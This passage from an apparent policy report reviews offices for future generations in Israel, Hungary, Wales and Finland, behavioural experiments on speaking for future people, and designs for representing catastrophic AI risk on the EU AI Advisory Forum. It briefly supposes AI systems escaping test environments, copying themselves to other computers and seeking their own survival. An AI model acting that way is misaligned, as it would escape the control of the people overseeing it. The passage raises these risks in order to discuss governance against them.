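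Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, report that the commissioner, former judge Shlomo Shoham, had up to four staff and about €400,000 a year. He had broad powers for such a small office. The Knesset had to send him every bill. If he thought one mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him as much time as he decided he needed to prepare an opinion. A summary of his opinion then went to the whole parliament with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, although a minister could refuse on grounds such as national security.

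Shoham's right to take his time let him hold up legislation. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, quotes him as saying that he rarely used this power, and then only behind the scenes, because it risked antagonizing everyone. The threat worked at least once, when Shoham hinted to government representatives that he might use the power and the Knesset quickly passed a law on integrating disabled children into ordinary schools. Over five years, 93 of the office's 166 legislative initiatives succeeded.

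Shoham's term ended in 2006, the year Lapid's old party lost all its seats, and nobody replaced him. The Knesset formally abolished the post in 2010. Members objected to the cost and to the office's authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it was "depriving us of our role", according to FDSD, a British charity that studies democracy and sustainability. Some religious members also suspected that Shoham's picture of the future was secular.

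### Hungary's ombudsman, 2008–2011

Hungary's parliament created its office in November 2007 by amending the law on ombudsmen. All five parties had agreed on the text and the vote was almost unanimous, according to the Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. To get that agreement, supporters had accepted a remit limited mainly to the environment.

Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008 for a six-year term. He had 35 staff and a budget of just under €1 million a year. He could demand information from private companies as well as the government, and he could challenge laws before the Constitutional Court. Recipients of his recommendations had 30 days to respond. He could also suspend official measures that harmed the environment while a court or authority reviewed them. He never did, partly because his staff was too small to defend such a step and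 partly because he thought it would turn an overseer into part of the government.

The office handled 422 complaints in its first 18 months. In one early success, it stopped a change to the development plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have covered more open ground and increased pollution.

Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. Converge, a sustainability research project, records that Fülöp's office became part of the general ombudsman's on 1 January 2012, under a 2011 law. He became a deputy who could investigate or give an opinion only with his superior's agreement. Fülöp had also clashed with a wealthy government supporter, and he resigned that September, though the deputy's post still exists.

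### The Welsh commissioner since 2016

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, currently 56, to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. It also has a commissioner advise and monitor these bodies. The commissioner shares oversight with the Auditor General, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026).

The commissioner can't delay or overturn a decision. But a public body has to follow the commissioner's formal recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or prefers another course of action. It must give its reasons for refusing, and its response becomes public. The office has 27 staff and about £1.6 million a year, which is less than £29,000 for each body it oversees.

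The best-known intervention concerned a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. The Progress Playbook (2025) reports that Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, intervened to prevent the spending. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road against the planning inspector's advice. But he cited its cost as well as its environmental impact, so he might have cancelled it without her intervention.

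Smaller changes are easier to trace. In a March 2026 written answer (Senedd, *WQ98173*), the Welsh Government credited the commissioner with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. But the Auditor General found that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe in 2023, told the BBC that he was frustrated with progress (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

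Researchers still tend to rate the Welsh office highly. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024) summarizes von Knebel's 2023 comparison of nine institutions, in which Wales scored 4.1 out of 5 and Israel 1.5. But longevity was one of the seven qualities that made up the score, so the Israeli office, which parliament had closed, was bound to do badly. It changed 93 laws in five years and might deserve a higher score.

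### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland gave the job of representing future generations to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future began as a temporary body in 1993, and parliament made it permanent in 2000. The committee has seventeen members from across the parties and a small secretariat. It prepares parliament's response to the government's regular reports on the country's long-term prospects, and it assesses how new technology may affect society. It has little opportunity to obstruct anyone because it doesn't normally handle bills.

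In 2013, the committee published a review of a hundred technologies that could transform Finland, and issued a new version five years later. The review gave legislators a common list to debate, but it's hard to name a law that changed because of it. Smith calls the committee relatively influential. Kopča reports doubt about whether it counts as a representative of future people, since its goal is to promote future interests rather than represent them.

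The committee has lasted more than thirty years. Its members are legislators, so parliament has less reason to see it as an outsider taking over parliament's work. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has asked the Welsh parliament to set up a similar committee.

### The UN declaration and the EU strategy

World leaders adopted a legally non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Member states "took note" of the Secretary-General's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations and agreed to review progress in 2028. According to Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, officials prepared terms of reference and a budget, but the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and the appointment is now on hold. Tilbury, who once held a similar office in Gibraltar, puts more hope in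 a planned network of contact officials across UN agencies.

The same summit adopted the Global Digital Compact, which led to the UN's scientific panel on AI. By August 2026 the panel had its members, but the UN still had no envoy for future generations. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* suggests philanthropic funding for the post. Private money might get the post started, but the envoy would then depend on donors, much as the AI safety groups do.

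The European Union adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in early March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible, also looks after youth, culture and sport. In the strategy, the Commission makes a "youth check" on major proposals part of its standard policymaking procedure and promises an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in 2028.

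*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef*, given at the launch of the EU's Intergenerational Fairness Strategy, referred to a chair for people not yet born or too young to speak for themselves. The chair was figurative because the EU has no independent office that could fill it. A coalition of civil society organizations had campaigned for a commissioner responsible for future generations. One of the coalition's coordinators responded to the strategy in JESC's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, subtitled "a cautious first step".

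### What each office could do

| Power | Israel | Hungary (to 2011) | Wales | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a decision | Yes, by taking time over an opinion | Yes, by suspending official measures | No | No |
| Demand information | From public bodies | From public bodies and companies | From public bodies | From ministries |
| Go to court | No | Yes | No | No |
| Advise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
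| Require a reply | No, though the Knesset had to debate the annual report | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, with published reasons | No |

The power to delay gets the most attention, but it would transfer badly to the AI Advisory Forum, which can only give advice. Access to a court would also be of limited use. Fülöp could go to the Constitutional Court because Hungary's constitution included a right to a healthy environment, but no European constitution includes a right to live under AI systems that people can still switch off.

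Access to information matters more. Shoham sometimes passed documents he had obtained to journalists and campaigners, who could then put pressure on the government. For AI, though, companies hold the most important documents. If an AI model escaped from its test environment, an office with Welsh-style powers could obtain the regulator's file on the incident but not the developer's; only the Hungarian office could have demanded both.

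A duty to reply places little burden on the recipient of a recommendation, who can still say no, but it forces somebody to read it and attach their name to any refusal.

### Whether offices that can obstruct are the first to go

Israel and Hungary had the two strongest offices and lost both, so several scholars have concluded that governments won't tolerate an office with real power. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, tested this idea on eight independent offices, four of which had closed or lost their independence. Rose counted an office as strong if its legal basis was at least as strong as an ordinary act of parliament and it had at least one power that others couldn't ignore.

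| Rose's classification | Still active | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Wales | Israel, Hungary's original office |
| Weak | Canada, Malta, Hungary's deputy commissioner | France, United Kingdom |

Two of the three strong offices have closed, compared with two of the five weak ones. That difference could easily be luck. If four of the eight offices had been picked at random to close, at least two of the strong ones would have been among them half the time. The evidence that strong offices are more likely to close is better if only the two that could delay decisions, in Israel and Hungary, count as strong. Random closures would have included both about 21 per cent of the time. But that narrower definition is the kind people think of after seeing which offices closed.

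The details of the cases further weaken the claim that the power to delay provoked legislators to act against these offices. Neither office used that power often, and Fülöp never used his, so legislators were reacting to something else, perhaps the threat of delay or just persistent criticism. Orbán's government also merged other ombudsmen's offices, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, and it weakened many other checks on its power. A weaker environmental office might have been merged too.

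Rose also found that every closure happened close to a change of government. Labour led the Welsh government for the commissioner's entire first decade, so nobody knew whether the office could survive such a change until Plaid Cymru took over in May 2026 and the test began. In *A Warning from the Future*, Derek Walker (2026) soon urged the new ministers to think a hundred years ahead. The government also has to set new well-being objectives and publish a report on future trends, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), so the office has work to do while ministers form a view of it.

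Hungary replaced a strong office with a weak one instead of abolishing it, which is the best evidence that weak offices survive more easily than strong ones. But weak offices elsewhere have fared badly, and their record is the best evidence against the idea. The French council closed after about two years, when its president resigned over nuclear tests and nobody filled the post. In Malta, all the members of the Guardian of Future Generations resigned in 2015 because they lacked the resources to do their job. The Guardian has members again, but its budget is only €70,000 a year.

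Rose concludes that offices of medium strength last longest. That's plausible, but with only eight cases, one or two closures could reverse the pattern, and the strength scores are rough. On Rose's scale of 21 design features, Hungary's deputy commissioner scores 13 and the Welsh commissioner 12, although the deputy needs permission to act and the Welsh commissioner doesn't. It is safer to conclude that an office needs people who would care if it closed. Smith quotes the policy scholar Jonathan Boston's warning that such offices have few friends and are bound to make enemies, which is the same problem Olson described.

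### Smith's case for public participation

Smith thinks an office can find allies among the public. He identifies three weaknesses in these offices' legitimacy: nobody elected them to constrain a parliament, they are easy to abolish, and one person can't know what a varied future population would want. The last two are harder to answer, but on the first he replies that an office borrows legitimacy from the parliament that created it and can close it.

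Shoham answered the third by saying that he tried to leave future people the widest range of choices. This aim sounds neutral and is close to Thompson's idea of protecting later citizens' control over their own decisions, but Smith objects that people disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. The objection also applies to AI. One adviser may want to preserve the option of living without powerful AI, while another may want to preserve the option of using it to cure diseases, and it may not be possible to keep both fully open.

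Smith recommends that the offices regularly involve the public, especially through mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. A varied group may notice interests that a single commissioner would miss, and politicians may hesitate to close an office that the public has helped to shape. Hungary's office involved the public to some extent through its complaints system. Fülöp received more than 200 substantive complaints a year and said there was "no need to invent new problems". But the system had only a few years to win supporters, and those it won didn't save the office.

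A mini-public could consider how much catastrophic risk from AI people should accept in return for its benefits, a question the Scientific Panel has no mandate to answer. The EU has experience with such panels. According to the European Youth Portal, a citizens' panel helped to shape its fairness strategy. But the members would all be living people, who might accept a risk that falls mainly on later generations, and they might also reach a decision the applicant dislikes.

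*Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), a collection edited by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, gives reasons not to expect too much from any one office. In one chapter, Michael MacKenzie describes four sources of short-term thinking: voters who prefer quick benefits, politicians who face re-election, lobbies with short-term interests, and the absence of future people from the discussion. A spokesperson directly addresses only the last of these.

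Anja Karnein's chapter suggests appointing several representatives, perhaps one each for the near, medium and distant future. That would suit AI risks quite well, since misuse mainly threatens people alive now, while a permanent loss of control threatens later generations too. A single representative for both groups would sometimes have to choose between them.

### What these offices have done about AI

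Rose and Hoffmann's accounts of the Israeli, Hungarian, Welsh and Maltese offices include no intervention on loss of control or on AI-enabled mass harm. Timing explains some of this, since Shoham, whose remit included technology, left office in 2006. Fülöp's remit covered the environment.

Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) describes AI and digital technology as one area of focus in the Welsh office's strategy for 2023–2030. It mentions gains for healthcare, transport and education, a shortage of digital skills, and the need for fairness and human rights. AI isn't among the strategy's five main missions, which cover subjects such as climate, health and the Welsh language. Finland's committee was more adventurous in 2021, when it questioned GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, as if it were an expert witness. The hearing showed legislators what the technology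 could do, but it wasn't an attempt to regulate it.

In Brussels, AI came up around the launch of the EU's fairness strategy mainly as a worry about future jobs, according to *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations* (Singh, 2026).

Most of these offices grew out of the sustainable development movement, and their staff know most about pollution, pensions and public health. An EU commissioner for future generations could therefore do the job very well without ever mentioning a runaway AI system. If the applicant wants someone to raise catastrophic AI risk, she should ask for a post with that risk written into its remit.

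### A reserved seat

The simplest design would reserve a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum for a specialist in catastrophic risk, as the AI Act already does for the cybersecurity agency ENISA. This would resemble Finland's committee, which also has a permanent place inside the institution it advises and no power to delay decisions.

The seat could have little effect. Its holder would be one of 180 members, and the others might stop thinking about the subject because it was now somebody else's job. The Finnish committee partly avoids this because its seventeen members also sit on other committees, where they can use what they learn.

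Malta's Guardian of Future Generations also has reserved seats, but little money. Four of its five members come from set fields such as business and the environment, and its entire budget wouldn't pay one experienced specialist in Brussels. Members of the EU AI Act's Advisory Forum receive nothing, so a seat reserved there for risks with no organized constituency would probably go to someone whose employer or donor could cover the cost.

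How the holder is chosen is another weak point. If the Commission picked the holder, it could choose an expert on power cuts who had never thought about loss of control. If AI safety groups picked the holder, they would get the privileged vote that critics disliked in Dobson's proposal for parliament.

### An advocate with a right of reply

In the second design, the Forum would have a paid advocate for people exposed to catastrophic risk. The advocate would see each draft opinion a few weeks before the Forum adopted it and could attach a reply. The Commission would have to answer the reply publicly and give reasons. This design is close to the Welsh model, but it borrows a deadline from Hungary and early access to drafts from Israel.

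Someone would have to choose what the advocate works on. Shoham's office wrote 145 position papers in five years with at most five people, or about six papers per person each year. At that rate, an advocate with one assistant might manage a dozen serious replies a year. That's probably enough for the Forum, but far too few to follow JTC 21 as well. The advocate would also need permission from CEN and CENELEC to see JTC 21's drafts.

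The most likely failure is that the Commission would answer every reply with the same standard text saying it had carefully considered the matter. In Wales, some public bodies have given the Act little or no explicit consideration, even though the law requires it and auditors check. A published refusal only matters if a journalist, a member of parliament or a rival official reads it.

An advocate who did the job well could also become unpopular. Tremmel (2021) argues in *Four Branches Model of Government* that offices for future generations should be able to propose laws but not delay or prevent them, because this limit protects their democratic legitimacy. The advocate would be well within that limit. But Israel's office could propose laws too, with some success, and the Knesset still closed it. If offices continue to be closed near changes of government, the advocate's budget would be most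 at risk around 2029, when a new Commission is due. A fixed term that ran past 2029 might help a little, although Fülöp's six-year term didn't protect him.

### A statement with every opinion

The third design would require the Forum to publish a short statement on how its advice affected the risk of catastrophe whenever it gave an opinion, but would create no post. The statement would resemble the summary of Shoham's views that went to the Knesset with each bill he examined and, to some extent, the EU's youth check. The important difference from Israel is that the Forum would be assessing its own advice.

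Suppose the Forum gives ten opinions a year, and nine concern subjects such as chatbot labels or hiring software. The members would soon get used to writing "no significant effect", and might reuse it from a template in the tenth opinion, about AI agents that can copy themselves to other computers. Requiring the statement only for opinions about agents and the most capable models would reduce this danger, as would asking the members to say what evidence would change their answer.

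The majority would also control the wording. If most members thought loss of control was science fiction, they could say so ten times a year in an official document, which would leave the applicant worse off than if they had said nothing. Letting a minority add its own paragraph would mostly solve this, though it would make the documents longer.

Few people would try to abolish such a duty, because it costs almost nothing and obstructs nobody, but they might not read the statements either. The duty would work better if the advocate wrote the statements, which would make the arrangement similar to Israel's but without the power to delay. At the Israeli office's old budget, unadjusted for two decades of inflation, this would cost the EU about €34,000 a year more than it now pays trade unions to take part in standard-setting.

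## Experiments: what changes when someone speaks for the future

The history of offices for future generations can't show how much difference a spokesperson makes, because nobody knows what Israel's parliament would have done without one. Researchers can make that comparison on a small scale by giving some groups a spokesperson and others none. They can also keep the same speakers and change how a group makes decisions.

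### One spokesperson in a group of three

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published the first such experiment in 2017, using 180 students at a Japanese university. The students sat in groups of three, and each group was one generation in a chain of five. A group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen with option A or 2,700 yen with option B. Option A lowered both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, which then chose between 2,700 and 1,800 yen. Option B left the amounts as they were.

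A group that chose A gained 900 yen and cost every later group 900 yen. Later groups could not reward or punish it.

| Group | Payoff if every group takes A | Payoff if every group takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Second | 2,700 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Third | 1,800 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Fourth | 900 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Total so far | 9,000 yen | 10,800 yen |

In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come. This member was still paid from the present group's money. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and gives the main result, which is that 28 per cent of groups without a spokesperson (7 of 25) chose option B, compared with 60 per cent of groups with one (21 of 35).

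The spokespeople seem to have changed other people's minds. Among ordinary members of groups with a spokesperson, 54 per cent ended up preferring B, against 28 per cent of students in groups without one. But 10 of the 33 spokespeople whose final view the researchers could identify preferred A, so giving people the role doesn't guarantee that they will play it. Spokespeople made the most difference in groups where some members were not inclined to share. When all three members were already inclined to share, about half the groups chose B with or without a spokesperson.

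The effect is large, but the evidence is weaker than 60 groups would suggest. The groups formed only twelve chains, and groups in the same chain were not independent, because each could see the earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard. The students could also see the next generation sitting in the waiting room, and some may have wanted to please the professors who ran the session.

Later versions of the game had similar results. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) had people play alone. Participants first imagined themselves in the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one, then returned to their own generation and made the real choice. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made them 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina,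 Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) studied the discussions themselves and found that a common reason for choosing A was fear that a later group would waste the sacrifice. An AI company makes a similar argument when it opposes a costly safeguard because its competitors will ignore it.

### Town planning, taxes and failures

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo calls this approach "future design". Saijo (2019, in *Future Design*) recalls proposing a "Ministry of the Future" of living people who would negotiate with everyone else, and says the proposal led to the first practical use in the Japanese town of Yahaba. In such workshops, some residents take the part of a future generation, others speak for the present, and the two sides try to agree on a plan for the district.

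Kuo and colleagues' review covers workshops on urban planning, forests, waste and public finance. In a workshop on municipal water, participants who took the future role produced markedly different visions for 2050. A large survey found that people who took a future perspective were more willing to accept higher water charges, especially if they were pessimistic about the future. Municipal water is a sensible subject for the method because pipes last for decades. But a workshop can't show what the same town would have decided without it, and a vision for 2050 doesn't commit anyone to paying for the pipes.

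Kuo and colleagues' own experiment, an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan, had a proper comparison group. In the survey, 469 people imagined travelling to 2050 in a time machine, wrote down what they saw, and then returned as "a representative for future generations". The other 481 skipped the exercise. Everyone then chose between carbon tax schemes and a scheme with no carbon tax. The exercise raised support for the tax by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the scheme. However, people's answers didn't affect their real tax bills. And because the comparison group wrote nothing, some of the effect may have come from spending extra minutes thinking about the environment rather than from speaking for future generations.

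The method has not always worked. In Bangladesh, it worked with rural residents but had little effect on urban ones. In another study, it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organizations, whether the organizations worked on current air pollution or long-term climate change.

The way a spokesperson describes future people may also matter. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies that used the same kind of game, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People sacrificed more when the benefit would go to future members of their own group, including their own nation, and chose more selfishly when it would go to outsiders. The hypothetical applicant might therefore persuade a national delegation more easily by talking about its own country's grandchildren than about humanity, although a runaway AI system would threaten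 both.

### A binding vote without a spokesperson

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested a different remedy. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

A fair share was therefore 10 units. When people decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than that, but the pools still collapsed. If four people take 10 units each and one takes 20, the group uses up 60, so one greedy member can ruin the pool for every later group. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth group.

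In another set of games, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median, which is the middle proposal. If three people propose 10 and two propose 20, the median is 10 and the group takes 50 in total. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

Voting worked only when it bound everyone. When it bound only three of the five participants, the other two could take as much as they liked, and in the researchers' simulations just 1.5 per cent of pools survived fifteen generations, compared with 84 per cent under full voting. This is a bad sign for safeguards that companies may decline, such as those in the voluntary Code of Practice.

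*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Some participants knew the limit, while others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without voting, groups refilled the pool 17 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 23 per cent when they didn't. With voting, the figures were 88 and 85 per cent.

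The researchers also separated two reasons why voting might help. In simulations, they applied the median rule to the amounts people had chosen without a vote. This shows how much the rule achieves if nobody changes their behaviour.

| Simulated share of groups that refill the pool | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 19% | 8% |
| Same choices, median applied afterwards | 33% | 56% |
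| Real vote | 90% | 78% |

When people knew the limit, most of the improvement came from changes in their behaviour, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of their restraint. When the limit was uncertain, most of it came from the mathematical effect of taking the median.

### A voice or a rule

In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, the spokesperson for the future changed what other members wanted, but the groups were still free to decide as they liked. Nobody spoke for the future in Hauser and colleagues' games, where voting preserved the shared pool because most people were already willing to protect it. If three of the five players had wanted to empty the pool, the group would have done so.

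On an AI committee, the applicant could easily be an outlier whose exact proposal doesn't affect a median vote. Suppose five members vote on how many months a company must test a model before release, and they propose 1, 2, 3, 6 and 24. The applicant proposed 24, but the median is 3, and it would still be 3 if she had proposed 60. To change the result, she has to persuade the member in the middle, which is what a spokesperson does. If she succeeds, a binding vote would stop the two least cautious members from ignoring the decision.

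Voting through delegates may work less well. Balmford and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided on behalf of others. National delegations on JTC 21 also vote on behalf of others, although industry engineers on a mirror committee are a rather different electorate from the one in that research.

### When a language model speaks for future people

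A language model can write as a person from 2050 at almost no cost. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual climate report, some read a letter from an imaginary person in 2050, and some read a letter written as if from their own child in 2050. GPT-4 wrote the letters, and each parent read about one future with strong climate policy and one without.

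Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point. They did not detectably change support for climate policy. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effects were -0.01 for the stranger's letter and -0.05 for the child's, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about a fifth of a point. Donations to a tree-planting charity rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Compared with parents who read the report, those who read a letter also thought the good future was less likely, which may have offset some of the effect of the extra empathy.

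One weakness of this result is that the analysis included only parents who read about both futures. That left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so more parents may have stopped reading the letters, and those who continued may have been unusual. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an imaginary grandchild would persuade a committee.

Conversation may work better than a letter. In *OceanChat* (2025), people who talked with an AI sea creature became more inclined to choose sustainable products than people who read scientific information, while a fixed text in the creature's voice had no detectable effect. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) compared spoken conversations with AI versions of a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson and an ordinary person. All four increased sustainable choices immediately, with no significant differences among them. Of the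 287 participants who returned about two months later, only those who had talked to the whale still chose differently from people who had talked to nobody. But choosing a product on a screen is a much smaller commitment than accepting a costly rule.

Some researchers want AI to represent people as well as persuade them. On the platform *Habermolt* (2026), an AI agent interviews a user, joins discussions when the user is away, and lets the user correct what it said. People who will be born in 2090 can't be interviewed or correct the agent. An agent that spoke for them would express its developers' guesses about their views, and if the subject were AI risk, the developer might be one of the companies under discussion.

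Even when AI agents simulate living people, their debate can be convincing without being accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested such agents against a Korean deliberative poll from 2017. It concludes that a simulation could have any one of three properties without the others: looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and having agents change position because of other speakers. A survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), found that people were less willing to join a discussion that used AI and expected it to be worse. Those who saw AI as risky, whom a discussion of AI risk would most need, were the most put off.

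### Experiments on views of AI risk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, spoke at Harvard and then answered objections from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose by only 6 points, because 61 per cent didn't change their answer. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was one of the two researchers.

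The breakdown by experience is more useful for judging what might happen on a committee. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the applicant's colleagues on an expert body will be closer to the self-described experts.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 815 Americans to different reading material. The 97 who read articles about severe dangers from AI changed their views substantially. The rest read a neutral text, and describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their views. The researchers asked for opinions right after the reading, so the change may not have lasted.

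Longer deliberations have mostly dealt with other AI subjects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 Americans who deliberated in October 2025 with a control group of 273, but the topic was software that makes decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. Forty randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. None of these studies assigned a participant to speak for future people, so the effect of a spokesperson on a discussion of AI risk remains untested.

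### From students to committee members

The students knew for certain that option A would cost the next group 900 yen. AI risk is more like a small chance of an enormous loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 90,000 yen is as bad on average as a certain loss of 900 yen, but 90,000 yen is 25 times the most a group could earn, and no laboratory can impose a loss that large. On a real committee, most years would also pass without a disaster, and each of those years would make the spokesperson look a little more alarmist.

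Committee members may also deny that the danger exists. Balmford and colleagues' participants knew there was a limit, though not exactly where it was. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Although 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. On a committee with similar views, a spokesperson would have to argue about the facts before asking for any sacrifice. She might have something new to tell her colleagues, since 63 per cent of those surveyed had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival.

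Employers are another obstacle. An engineer who accepts a €2 million test may have to explain it to a manager, whereas a student who gives up a share of 900 yen answers to nobody. The applicant could convince everyone in the room and still lose because the people who instruct them weren't there. The proportion of spokespeople matters too. One student in three spoke for the future, and the Advisory Forum would need about 60 spokespeople among its 179 members to match that.

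It helps the applicant that committee members could themselves die in an engineered epidemic, whereas the students lost nothing when a later group suffered. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, found that people protected a shared resource better when they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it themselves. This effect disappeared when they also heard recordings of people chatting, which the researchers think may have made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely.

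Together, the experiments make it plausible that a spokesperson would change what a small working group discusses and sometimes what it recommends. They don't justify expecting a jump from 28 to 60 per cent. The 11-point effect in Taiwan may be a better guess for a real committee, but the participants there had nothing to lose by agreeing.

### A trial on real committees

A direct test would need many committees. Suppose 120 working groups on AI agreed to take part, drawn from expert groups, advisory boards and national standards committees in several countries. A lottery would divide them into three sets of forty. Groups in the first set would carry on as before. Those in the second would each get an extra AI specialist as an ordinary member. Those in the third would each get a specialist from the same pool, but in a reserved seat with a written duty to speak for people exposed to catastrophic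 risk, including future people. The trial would run for two years, the length of a term on the Advisory Forum.

A member in a reserved seat brings knowledge as well as a duty to speak for others, so some groups have an ordinary specialist instead, for comparison. If those groups do just as well, the duty added nothing. A second lottery could also test a rule by requiring half the groups of each kind to answer any member's written objection before they adopt a text.

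The researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to see which groups prevented one, so they would have to judge the groups' texts. Each year every group could review three practice drafts, two of them with known faults. One might cover AI agents but lack any way to stop an agent that copies itself to other computers, another might cover hiring software but omit a check for discrimination, and the third might be a harmless rule on chatbot labels. Assessors who don't know which group wrote each review would record what it caught. The hiring draft would show whether attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms, as critics fear, and the label draft would show whether spokespeople demand unnecessary safeguards. The researchers should also compare the first and final versions of the groups' real texts, because members may take more care over an exercise than over a draft that could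 cost their employer money.

Anonymous questionnaires every six months would help show whether the spokesperson has persuaded members whose votes haven't changed. If company employees privately come to agree with the spokesperson but keep voting as before, their employers' instructions are keeping them from changing their votes.

By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect as large as Kamijo and colleagues found takes about 37 groups of each kind, so forty of each would be just enough. Detecting an 11-point effect would take about 290 of each, which is probably more AI committees than would ever agree to take part. Scoring several drafts from each group would help, but less than adding groups would.

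If the 80 specialists worked half-time, at the €90,000 a year assumed earlier for an experienced employee, their salaries would come to €7.2 million. The Advisory Forum could contribute a few groups without a change in the law, because it can already set up sub-groups and invite outside experts. It would be harder to persuade members to let a lottery decide who joins them. If the ordinary specialists catch as many of the missing safeguards as the spokespeople do, legislators could drop the reserved seat and add catastrophic risk to the subjects a committee's members must cover.
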